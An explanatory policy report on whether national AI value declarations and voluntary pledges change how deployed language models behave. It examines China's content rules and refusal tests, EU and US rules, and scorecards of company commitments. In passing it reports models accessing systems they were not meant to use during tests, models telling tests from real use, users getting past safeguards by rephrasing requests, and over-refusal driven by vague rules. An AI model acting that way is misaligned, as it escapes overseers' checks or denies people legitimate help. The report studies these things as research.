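# Do National AI Value Declarations Change How Deployed Models Behave?

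## What national AI value declarations are and how a model's behavior is set

Since about 2019, governments have published statements of the values they want artificial intelligence to respect, some alone and others jointly at summits or through international organizations. Such a statement is a value declaration, whether or not it binds anyone. Many declarations include fairness, human oversight and human rights, and China's rules invoke the "core socialist values". Over the same years, companies put language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, into everyday use. The question is whether the declarations change deployed behavior, meaning what a model says, refuses or does in a product or service people can use, as distinct from the behavior prescribed in official or company documents.

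Whether a national value declaration changes how models behave depends largely on enforcement. Where a state has turned its declared values into duties for companies, models do seem to behave differently in ways that match the rules, and most of the evidence comes from China. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, found that Chinese-developed models refuse the same political request more often when it concerns China than when it concerns a foreign or fictional place. It is less clear how much of this difference the rules caused, and Liu and colleagues do not claim to know. The American purchasing principles date only from 2025 and work through contracts, so researchers have had less behavior to examine. It is hard to trace anything a chatbot says or refuses to the voluntary declarations that most governments have endorsed, but this does not show that the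 declarations had no effect.

### The main families of declaration

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard agreed between governments. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, revised the text in 2023 and 2024. Under one of its five principles, everyone who builds or operates AI should respect "democratic and human-centred values" and provide for human agency and oversight. A month after the OECD adopted the original text, the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed a set of principles drawn from it.

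UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a much wider reach, with 193 member states. They adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) in November 2021. Member states are to apply it "on a voluntary basis", and the drafters expected them to carry its values into legislation, regulations and business guidelines.

The next group of declarations came from a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union affirmed that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", according to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Six months later, the EU and ten countries, including the United States but not China, agreed the text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for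 safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which adds the protection of "democratic values". In Paris in February 2025, India, China and more than 50 other countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign, according to Krishnamurthy's *AI Action Summit* (2025). Both signed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles" and to respect for national sovereignty. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) puts the number of countries and organizations supporting it at 88, while the ministry lists 92. American chatbots probably did not change their answers each time the United States signed or declined to sign.

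The European Union also began with a non-binding text, the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that an expert group appointed by the European Commission wrote in 2019. *Recital 27*, part of the explanatory preamble to the EU AI Act, describes their content as "seven non-binding ethical principles". These are human control of AI systems, technical soundness and safety, privacy and proper data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability for results. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes that most regulators around the world stopped at guidelines and recommendations, while the EU went on to adopt binding rules. Those rules have been in force since August 2024.

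The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) contains both values and rules. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Communist Party's official list of twelve values, which includes prosperity, democracy, patriotism, and friendship. The same clause also forbids certain content, including incitement to overturn the socialist system, separatism, and material that harms the nation's image.

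The American declaration is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July. It sets out two Unbiased AI Principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The second requires language models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The order governs which models federal agencies may buy. It does not regulate models in the private market, on the stated ground that the government should hesitate to do so.

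The families overlap in vocabulary more than in content. The OECD text counts diversity and social justice among the values to respect, while the American order treats "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts a model's output. The United States has endorsed both texts, although the same answer could satisfy the first and breach the second. The texts also differ in how easily a reader can predict from them what a compliant model would say. Nobody can specify what reply "human-centric" requires to a given question, so hardly any reply could count as a breach. But a model that follows a ban on inciting separatism should refuse certain requests about Tibet or Xinjiang. This difference is one reason much of the research deals with China.

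### Where a model's behavior is set

A language model takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model's output fits the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such systems, unlike ordinary software, learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. A government that wants a model to behave a certain way therefore has to influence one of the several points where people shape its output, rather than simply have a line of code changed.

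In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns facts, styles and slants together from enormous collections of text. Liu and colleagues cite work by Waight and others showing that these collections include state-controlled media, and that exposure to it can shift a model toward more favorable portrayals of the leaders and institutions it promotes. This can happen without the developer intending it.

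In post-training, the next stage, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other models rate its attempts, and adjust its weights to make highly rated answers more likely. The model learns at this stage to respond as an assistant and to decline some requests. Researchers often summarize the result as a refusal rate, the share of test prompts the model declines. Several companies also publish a model specification, which describes how their model should behave. The best known are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution.

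A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the provider, or a business building on the provider's model, places before the user's conversation, usually hidden from the user. An engineer can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model.

A service filter is separate software that blocks or replaces prompts or answers without changing the model. It can remove an answer from the screen after the model has begun to write it. The Chinese measures apply to both the filter and the model's weights, because they require providers who discover illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the model through further training.

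The crudest method is regional blocking, in which a company withholds its service from a country or the country cuts the service off. Article 20 of the Chinese measures provides for "technical measures" against foreign services that do not meet the rules. Blocking changes which models people in a country can use, but not how any model behaves. Whether it counts as an effect of the declaration depends on whether the question is about what people encounter or how models behave.

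Where a behavior is set matters a good deal once a developer releases an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Every copy keeps the effects of training text and post-training, while the system prompt, the filter and the regional block stay with the provider. Liu and colleagues point out that a restriction in the provider's surrounding software therefore applies only to that provider's service, whereas one absorbed into the weights accompanies each later copy and adaptation, including those in countries where the original rule has no force. A new owner can still train a refusal away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that safeguards on open-weight models are easier to remove, and that developers cannot recall such models after release.

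What a study can show depends on whether it tests a company's chat app, its downloaded model, or both. If the app refuses a question that the same version of the model answers when downloaded, the restriction is probably in the app's filter or system prompt. If both refuse, it is probably in the weights. A study that tests only the app cannot distinguish these cases, and one that tests only downloaded weights may miss most of what the company does to comply with the law in its home country.

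### From declaration to deployed behavior

A declared value usually has to pass through several groups of people to reach a model, and each handover can fail. A government announces the value. Legislators, regulators or purchasing officers turn it into a binding rule or a contract term. A developer then writes the rule into its specification or internal policies, and its engineers train the model or build a filter to follow it.

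The step from declaration to rule is the easiest to check because both are public. In Europe, the declaration carried over into law. According to the EU AI Act's *Recital 7*, the common rules for high-risk systems should take the 2019 ethics guidelines into account. UNESCO's recommendation often did not lead to matching rules. It rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, yet UNESCO's members include countries known for mass surveillance, as IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out when the recommendation was adopted. In China and the United States, the government issued the value and the duty together, so there was hardly a separate step between them.

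Limited scope and the latitude left to developers both make it harder for a national rule to determine a model's specification. The Chinese measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. A developer can therefore comply fully in China and release something different abroad. The American order instructs officials to "avoid over-prescription" and lets vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a system prompt, a specification or evaluation results. A vendor could meet that part through disclosure alone, without changing the model.

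Vague rules can also lead a company to restrict too much. Its staff must decide what the core socialist values imply for a question about, say, a factory strike. Liu and colleagues expect them to err toward refusing, because an unnecessary refusal carries very little legal risk compared with letting prohibited content through. Chinese standards bodies have reduced the guesswork. One standard, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), names more than 30 specific safety risks and, CSET notes, includes guidelines on answering questions about China's political system. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* cautions that the stricter measures in the final national version may be hard to enforce because competition in the Chinese industry is fierce and new models appear quickly.

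Training a model to follow a written specification means adjusting billions of numbers, and the result may only come close to the behavior described. It may also match the specification in English but less reliably in other languages. The inner workings of models remain poorly understood, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says, and current techniques lower failure rates, but not enough for many high-stakes uses. Outsiders rarely see the training, so if a company promises neutrality in its published specification and its model leans one way, they cannot easily tell whether the company tried and failed or never tried very hard.

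Users still get around safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps, and Liu and colleagues found that the models with the strictest refusals were not the hardest to circumvent. Tests before release can also be misleading, because models now distinguish a test from real use more often.

A developer could also read a declaration and act on it with no law in between. The OECD addresses its principles to "all AI actors", including companies, and the governments at Seoul took note of safety commitments that AI companies had made. A model's behavior can also influence a declaration. The American order cites, as part of its justification, a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings when users asked for pictures. A company embarrassed by such behavior has its own reasons to fix it.

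### What it means to constrain a model

In this report, a declaration constrains a model if the declaration and the rules derived from it make the model's deployed behavior differ from what it would have been without them. Let *Y*(1) be a model's refusal rate on some set of prompts with the rules in place, and *Y*(0) the rate the same model would have had without them. The constraint is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). Researchers can observe only one of these two rates for any one model at any one time.

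A model's score against a declared value measures compliance, which is useful to know but is often mistaken for constraint as defined here. Suppose a government declares that AI should be truthful, and a company's model scores very well on truthfulness. If the company had been training for accurate answers all along because customers complain about wrong ones, the constraint is zero. A rule can also have a large effect on a model that still breaks it. For example, a model might give partisan answers to 20% of political questions despite a neutrality rule, when it would have given them to 50% without the rule.

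Since *Y*(0) cannot be observed, any evidence that declarations constrain models has to be indirect. One example is a documented chain in which a law cites the declaration, a company policy cites the law, and a product change cites the policy. Such a record can show how an effect came about but not how large it was, and companies sometimes credit a law for a decision they had already made.

If models behaved steadily before a rule took effect and differently afterward, the timing suggests that the rule caused the change. Timing alone is weak evidence, though, because developers replace their models every few months and change many things at once.

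Differences by jurisdiction are more informative, especially when one company's product behaves differently where a rule applies. If the underlying model is the same, its training text can't explain the difference. Comparing Chinese companies' models with American ones is a much less controlled test. Liu and colleagues warn that a model's origin reflects training data, architecture and the developer's own choices as well as the regulatory environment, so a gap between countries does not show what regulation caused.

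Researchers can distinguish a specific restriction from general caution by checking whether a model's refusals concentrate on the topics a declaration names. A generally cautious model refuses awkward requests of all kinds, while a model under a rule about national unity should refuse mostly when national unity comes up. Changing only the country in a request makes the test sharper, since general caution should depend little on which country is named.

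The last test compares settings with stronger and weaker enforcement. If rules cause the effect, it should be larger for a public chatbot that must pass a security assessment than for an exempt research model, and larger under a contract that an agency can terminate than under a summit communiqué. An effect of equal size in all these settings would suggest another cause.

Of the three other causes that often come up, training data complicates the Chinese case most. Models that learned from text written under censorship may reproduce its omissions and slant even without any AI rule. That would still be a kind of state influence, but one that predates the 2023 measures and would continue if they were repealed. Slanted training text tends to produce slanted or ignorant answers, whereas a stock refusal on a subject the model can discuss when the question is reworded suggests post-training or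 a filter.

The second is market demand. Buyers want products that are safe, accurate and inoffensive, and companies supply them. One hope stated in the OECD text is that trustworthiness will become "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace". To the extent that this has happened, companies have commercial reasons to follow the principles, so a good record is poor evidence that the principles changed anything. However, demand should produce similar behavior wherever customers are similar, whatever the local law.

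Reputational pressure works faster than rules, and a bad headline can lead a developer to change a model's behavior within days. Checking whether the behavior changed after the scandal or after the rule can help show which one caused it, but the two are hard to separate when the scandal also prompted the rule.

### Difference-in-differences with invented numbers

Difference-in-differences is a standard way for economists to estimate *Y*(0) when a policy applies to some groups and not others. They subtract the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a country introduces a content rule. Researchers give the same political prompts to models under the rule and to other models, once before it takes effect and once after.

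| Group | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models under the rule | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Other models | 2% | 4% | +2 points |

The estimated effect is (40 − 10) − (4 − 2) = 28 percentage points. Refusals in the comparison group rose by two points, which suggests that the affected models would have gone from 10% to 12% without the rule. They went to 40%, which is 28 points higher. The estimate applies only to the models under the rule, not to how the rule would have affected the others.

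The estimate depends on the assumption that the affected models would have reached 12% without the rule. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, call the key condition parallel trends, meaning that without the policy, the average outcome in both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups may start from different levels, as they do here. If the affected developers would have become more cautious anyway, and their models would have reached 25% without the rule, the true effect is 15 points. The estimate also depends on whether the trend is measured in points or proportions. Refusals in the comparison group rose by two points, which was also a doubling. If doubling was the common trend, the affected models would have reached 20% without the rule, and the effect falls to 20 points. The table doesn't show which of these assumptions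 is right.

A baseline test is unreliable if developers have already changed their models in anticipation of a rule. China issued its measures in July 2023 and they took effect that August, so companies had at least some weeks to prepare. In the invented case, suppose that developers who expected the rule had already raised refusals from 5% to 10% before the first test. Without the rule, the models would have reached only 7%, so the rule's full effect is 33 points.

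A rule can also affect models in the comparison group, which is called spillover. A foreign company might adopt the same restrictions to sell in the regulated market, or build its product on an open-weight model that has them. The rule would then have caused part of the two-point rise among the "other" models, and subtracting the full rise would underestimate the rule's effect.

Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together in earlier periods. Roth and colleagues caution that these checks often lack the statistical power to detect a divergence, and that analyzing only the cases that pass can itself distort the results. They describe a more transparent alternative, which is to assume that the divergence after the policy was no larger than the largest one before it. If the trends had previously differed by at most five points, the effect in the example would lie between 23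 and 33. The usual margins of error also assume many independent units in both groups, but only a few companies build leading language models, and ten models from three developers are not ten independent observations.

Few studies of AI rules have a measurement from before the rule, and many apply the same subtraction to topics instead of dates. Suppose models from the regulated country refuse 30% of political prompts and 10% of equally sensitive non-political ones, while models from elsewhere refuse 8% and 6%. The gaps are 20 and 2 points, and the difference between them is 18. This subtraction removes the effect of any general caution that applies equally to both kinds of prompt. It assumes that, without the rule, the two groups would have had the same gap between political and other topics. A difference in training text is enough to make that assumption false.

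## Scorecards of summit pledges and voluntary commitments

Most of what outsiders know about whether companies keep voluntary AI pledges comes from scorecards. A scorer breaks a pledge into items, looks for evidence that each signatory did what it promised, and adds up the points. Scorers usually do this once, with no earlier score or comparison group, so they can measure whether companies did what they pledged but not whether the pledge caused them to do it. Nearly all the items concern documents and procedures, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of how a company's models answer.

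### The 2023 White House commitments

Seven AI companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find dangerous behavior), share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change. The White House set no penalties and created no way to monitor the results.

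In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company met 53% of the items. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cutoff, scored lowest with 13%.

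Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but many of them passed automatically because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do averaged 84%. Protection of model weights had the lowest average, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another because Palantir has a zero in the text and full marks in the table of scores. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on weight protection may only mean that a company does not disclose its security arrangements.

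None of the 30 items tests what a model says or refuses. The closest are those on marking audio and images, which concern a feature of the product. A company earned the basic red-teaming points for holding the tests, regardless of the results. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit steps toward a goal even when a company's other conduct worked against it.

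The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, the gap doesn't show that the pledge worked. The extra time probably doesn't explain the gap either, since both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Every company met the item on reporting its models' capabilities, which is unsurprising because those reports help to sell the models.

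### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. They were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The promise not to deploy could directly affect which models people can use, but it applies only if a company decides that its model exceeds the thresholds the company itself set.

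The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the signatories when the deadline passed. Ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-minus. By December 2025, four more companies had joined, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the six signatories with nothing comparable: Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, Minimax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

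*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" earned more credit than "we may consider". Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and it measures what the frameworks commit companies to, not whether companies kept those commitments. The researchers are from SaferAI, a nonprofit that, as they disclose, also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

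The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger action on catastrophic AI risk, publishes a broader AI Safety Index that also covers companies that never signed at Seoul, such as DeepSeek. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). They relied largely on public material and on a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. The reviewers, several of whom are prominent advocates with strong views on the danger, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Those commitments closely resemble the central Seoul pledge.

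The same companies get very different marks depending on the scorecard:

| Company | 2023 White House pledges (Wang and colleagues) | Text of safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (Axios) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | Fourth place |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | Failing grade |

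Even the ranking of companies differs between scorecards. Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the text of its framework, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to differences in what each rubric counts. Meta's framework makes more explicit commitments, while other scorecards also give credit for safety research and the reports that accompany new models.

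### A late safety report

Outsiders tried to hold Google to one of these pledges after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety testing, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained that the company considered the release "experimental". Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google appeared to have broken its 2023 promise to the White House to report on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art.

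A week later Google published a six-page report known as a model card. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series was generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "coming soon". One AI governance expert called the model card "meager", and Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". On 28 April Google added 17 pages on specific evaluations, which described significant though not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME.

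That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. They also complained that Google had not disclosed whether the UK's AI Security Institute was among the model's outside testers. Google then told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute.

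Whether Google broke its pledges depends on details the pledges left open. A company can argue that an experimental version is not a major release, and a promise to report publicly on a model's capabilities does not set a deadline. The argument about "experimental" seems weak because anyone could use the model for free. The argument about timing is stronger, though a safety report is much less useful to the public if it comes out a month after the product.

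Google would have failed a yes-or-no item on safety evaluations on 10 April and passed it in May, and the score would not have shown the 34 days in between. It is also unclear whether the criticism sped up the disclosure. The model card followed the Fortune story by a week, but Google had said all along that it regarded the release as experimental, and it may have already planned the card. Both sides were arguing about documentation, not about how Gemini answered its users.

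### The G7 code and the governments' own record

In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima code. Its eleven parts cover testing, incident reporting, security, the marking of AI-generated content and similar matters. The principles behind it also ask developers to respect human rights, fairness, democracy and "human-centricity", so it comes closer to a value declaration than the other company pledges. But, as Wang and colleagues note, companies have not signed it as they did the White House commitments, which makes it harder to hold a particular company to it.

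The OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code in February 2025. Developers answer a standard questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organizations took part in the first round. The common format makes companies easier to compare, but they describe themselves and the OECD does not grade their answers. A developer might describe its bias testing at length without saying how often its model gave biased answers.

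The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores the governments themselves. For each selected summit promise, its analysts give every member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failure. They then average the scores and convert the result to a percentage, so an average of +0.5 becomes 75%. The G7 would score 50% whether every member partly kept a promise or half kept it fully and half failed. The analysts look for government actions such as new laws, funding or international meetings, so a government could earn full marks for promoting the Hiroshima code even if no developer changed a model.

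Governments have been slow to carry out even rules that bind their own agencies. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University checked whether the US government had met 45 requirements in two executive orders and a statute on AI. Using public information, they could verify fewer than 40% of them. Nearly half of the agencies they examined had not published the required inventory of their AI uses. Agencies may have done some of this work without announcing it, but an inventory loses much of its purpose if the public can't see it.

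A later audit found more inventories, but most were flawed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed their current or planned uses of AI, but 15 of those lists had gaps or errors. In 2024, the office found that agencies had met all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it checked from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Many of these were narrow tasks with deadlines, such as setting up a council or a hiring task force. It is much easier to complete such tasks, and to prove they are complete, than to make an agency's AI systems fair.

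### Counting the words

Moreno and Aaronson of George Washington University compared what chatbot companies say about "responsible AI" with what they document. The university summarized the study in *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025). The researchers read company websites and technical documentation and questioned four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Only Google and OpenAI mentioned responsible AI or anything similar on their websites. In the technical documentation of Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, responsible-AI concepts made up 0.004% of the words.

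That is one word in 25,000, which suggests that the people who write technical documentation rarely use the vocabulary of summits. It is weak evidence about anything else. Engineers who spent a year reducing racial bias might write about "error rates across subgroups" and add nothing to the count, depending on which terms the researchers searched for. Most of a technical report covers subjects such as computing, benchmarks and programming interfaces, so a longer report could lower the percentage even if the company did more safety work. A company could also raise the percentage tenfold just by adding a page of principles.

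The interviews with the chatbots come closer to measuring deployed behavior. The chatbots gave vague or evasive answers about fairness, inclusivity and democratic values, which the university's summary presents as a sign that these principles are not part of their training. But a model can't reliably report how its developers trained it, and its answers about fairness may not predict whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. A researcher could test this by giving each chatbot pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

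### The pledges of 2026

The governments at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 agreed to cooperate voluntarily in areas such as skills, access to AI resources and trustworthy systems. These commitments are mostly for governments to carry out, so a scorer can check very little of them in a particular chatbot. A group of developers separately promised at the summit to share anonymized findings on how people use AI and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures. The testing promise could well matter to users, because testing a model in Hindi may reveal failures that English tests miss. But a company could keep this promise without fixing the failures it finds.

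President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (which the White House now lists under SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but Trump called it morally binding (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It asks each company for internal controls on its most advanced models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee them all.

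Unusually for such a pledge, part of the accord concerns what models do. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the companies are to keep their models from breaking into or otherwise accessing computer systems they were not meant to use. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which their models did something similar during tests. This gave them strong reasons to fix the problem even before the accord, so if such incidents become rarer, the accord will deserve at most part of the credit.

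The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. No deadline has passed, so nobody can score the accord yet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

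By February 2027, a scorer could mark five milestones as met for each company without learning whether any model had stopped entering systems it should not. Counting incidents before and after the accord would be more informative, but outsiders know about many of these incidents only because the companies disclosed them. A company could therefore lower its count by disclosing less.

### Publishing a promise and keeping it

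The main objection to scorecards is that they reward publication. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for work that a company kept private. Stelling and colleagues judged only the frameworks, and they concede that this may underrate a company with strong practices and a thin document, and overrate one with a detailed document and poor follow-through. A large company with a policy department has an advantage. Mistral told Axios that the AI Safety Index penalizes open-source efforts like its own, because businesses that use its open-weight models can build in their own safety controls. That complaint may be fair, but it does not explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul.

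Defenders of scorecards can fairly reply that a published promise lets outsiders notice when a company breaks it. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, as Stelling and colleagues point out. An earlier draft of the framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and the final version, which xAI released a month after the model, no longer contained them. Outsiders could not have seen this if xAI had kept its drafts private. The reviewers who found that four companies had weakened their promises to pause also needed the earlier versions for comparison.

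Publishing a promise helps if the promise is precise enough that a company can be shown to have broken it. Google could contest the charge over Gemini because its pledges set no date. A promise to take "appropriate" measures is even safer for the company. Legislatures can also make published commitments enforceable. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of that framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that expects to be fined for breaking its own framework may promise less.

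Outsiders have no such check on the review process that leading AI companies agreed with the White House in August 2026. The process lets the government examine their most advanced models, and the government may be able to tell whether they are complying. The public cannot, because the terms are secret, as Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president that September to release them.

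## Content rules in China and model rules in the European Union

A government can make its declared values binding by regulating what a model answers or how the developer manages and documents the model. China regulates answers in detail, and even limits how many harmless questions out of 300 a chatbot may refuse. The European Union mostly regulates how developers of general-purpose models handle serious risks and what they report about them. The Chinese rules are therefore much easier to compare with how deployed models behave, although outsiders still can't repeat the official test.

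### From core socialist values to 31 risks

China's internet regulator at first proposed to apply the twelve core socialist values to every chatbot answer, although some of them, such as prosperity and friendship, are hard to apply that way. Its draft of April 2023 read, "Content generated using generative AI shall embody the Core Socialist Values", as Zhang reported in *China's New AI Regulations* (2023).

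The final version of the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, from July 2023, is milder. Article 4 replaces "embody" with "uphold" and applies the requirement to the people who provide or use the service instead of to the content. A recipe complies as long as it contains nothing that the article prohibits.

Article 17 also requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator if their services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes ordinary public chatbots. But neither article specifies how to assess whether a model upholds the values.

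In February 2024 a national standards committee known as TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003), which lists 31 safety risks. The first eight appear under the heading "Contains content that violates the socialist core values concept" and closely follow Article 4: subversion, harm to national security or the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, false and harmful information, and anything else the law prohibits. The document thus turns the values into a list of things a model must not produce, and nothing under the heading corresponds to prosperity or friendship.

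Nine more risks involve discrimination, for example by sex, age or region of origin. Five concern business, including copyright infringement and trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter for sensitive services such as medical advice.

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, translated by CSET as *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists the same 31 risks as the earlier version. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business helped draft both versions, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

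The standard is recommended, so companies can in theory ignore it. Bit Wise noted in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer of the 2024 draft for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the standard may still become binding in practice. The draft gave detailed guidelines on the documents companies must submit when applying to launch a service.

### Keyword lists, question banks and pass marks

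A company preparing an assessment builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords and updates it at least once a week. It needs at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under core socialist values and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the company decides what the other 7,500 cover. It screens training data and users' requests with keywords, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) and human checks.

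The company also writes its own test questions. It needs at least 2,000 that might prompt content posing one of the 31 risks, at least 500 that the model should refuse, and at least 500 that the model should answer. It updates the first two sets at least once a month.

The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. Regulators evidently don't want chatbots to refuse every question about China, and may prefer a favorable answer to no answer. In the 2024 document, TC260 told companies to check what users type so as to "guide the model to generate positive" content, but the 2025 standard omits this instruction.

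The company then draws random samples and marks them. These are the main tests in the 2025 standard:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in that sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Model's answers, checked by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | 100 |
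| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. A polite refusal would normally count as acceptable, so a model that refused everything would do very well on the checks of its answers and on the questions it should refuse. It would fail only because of the limit on refusing legitimate questions.

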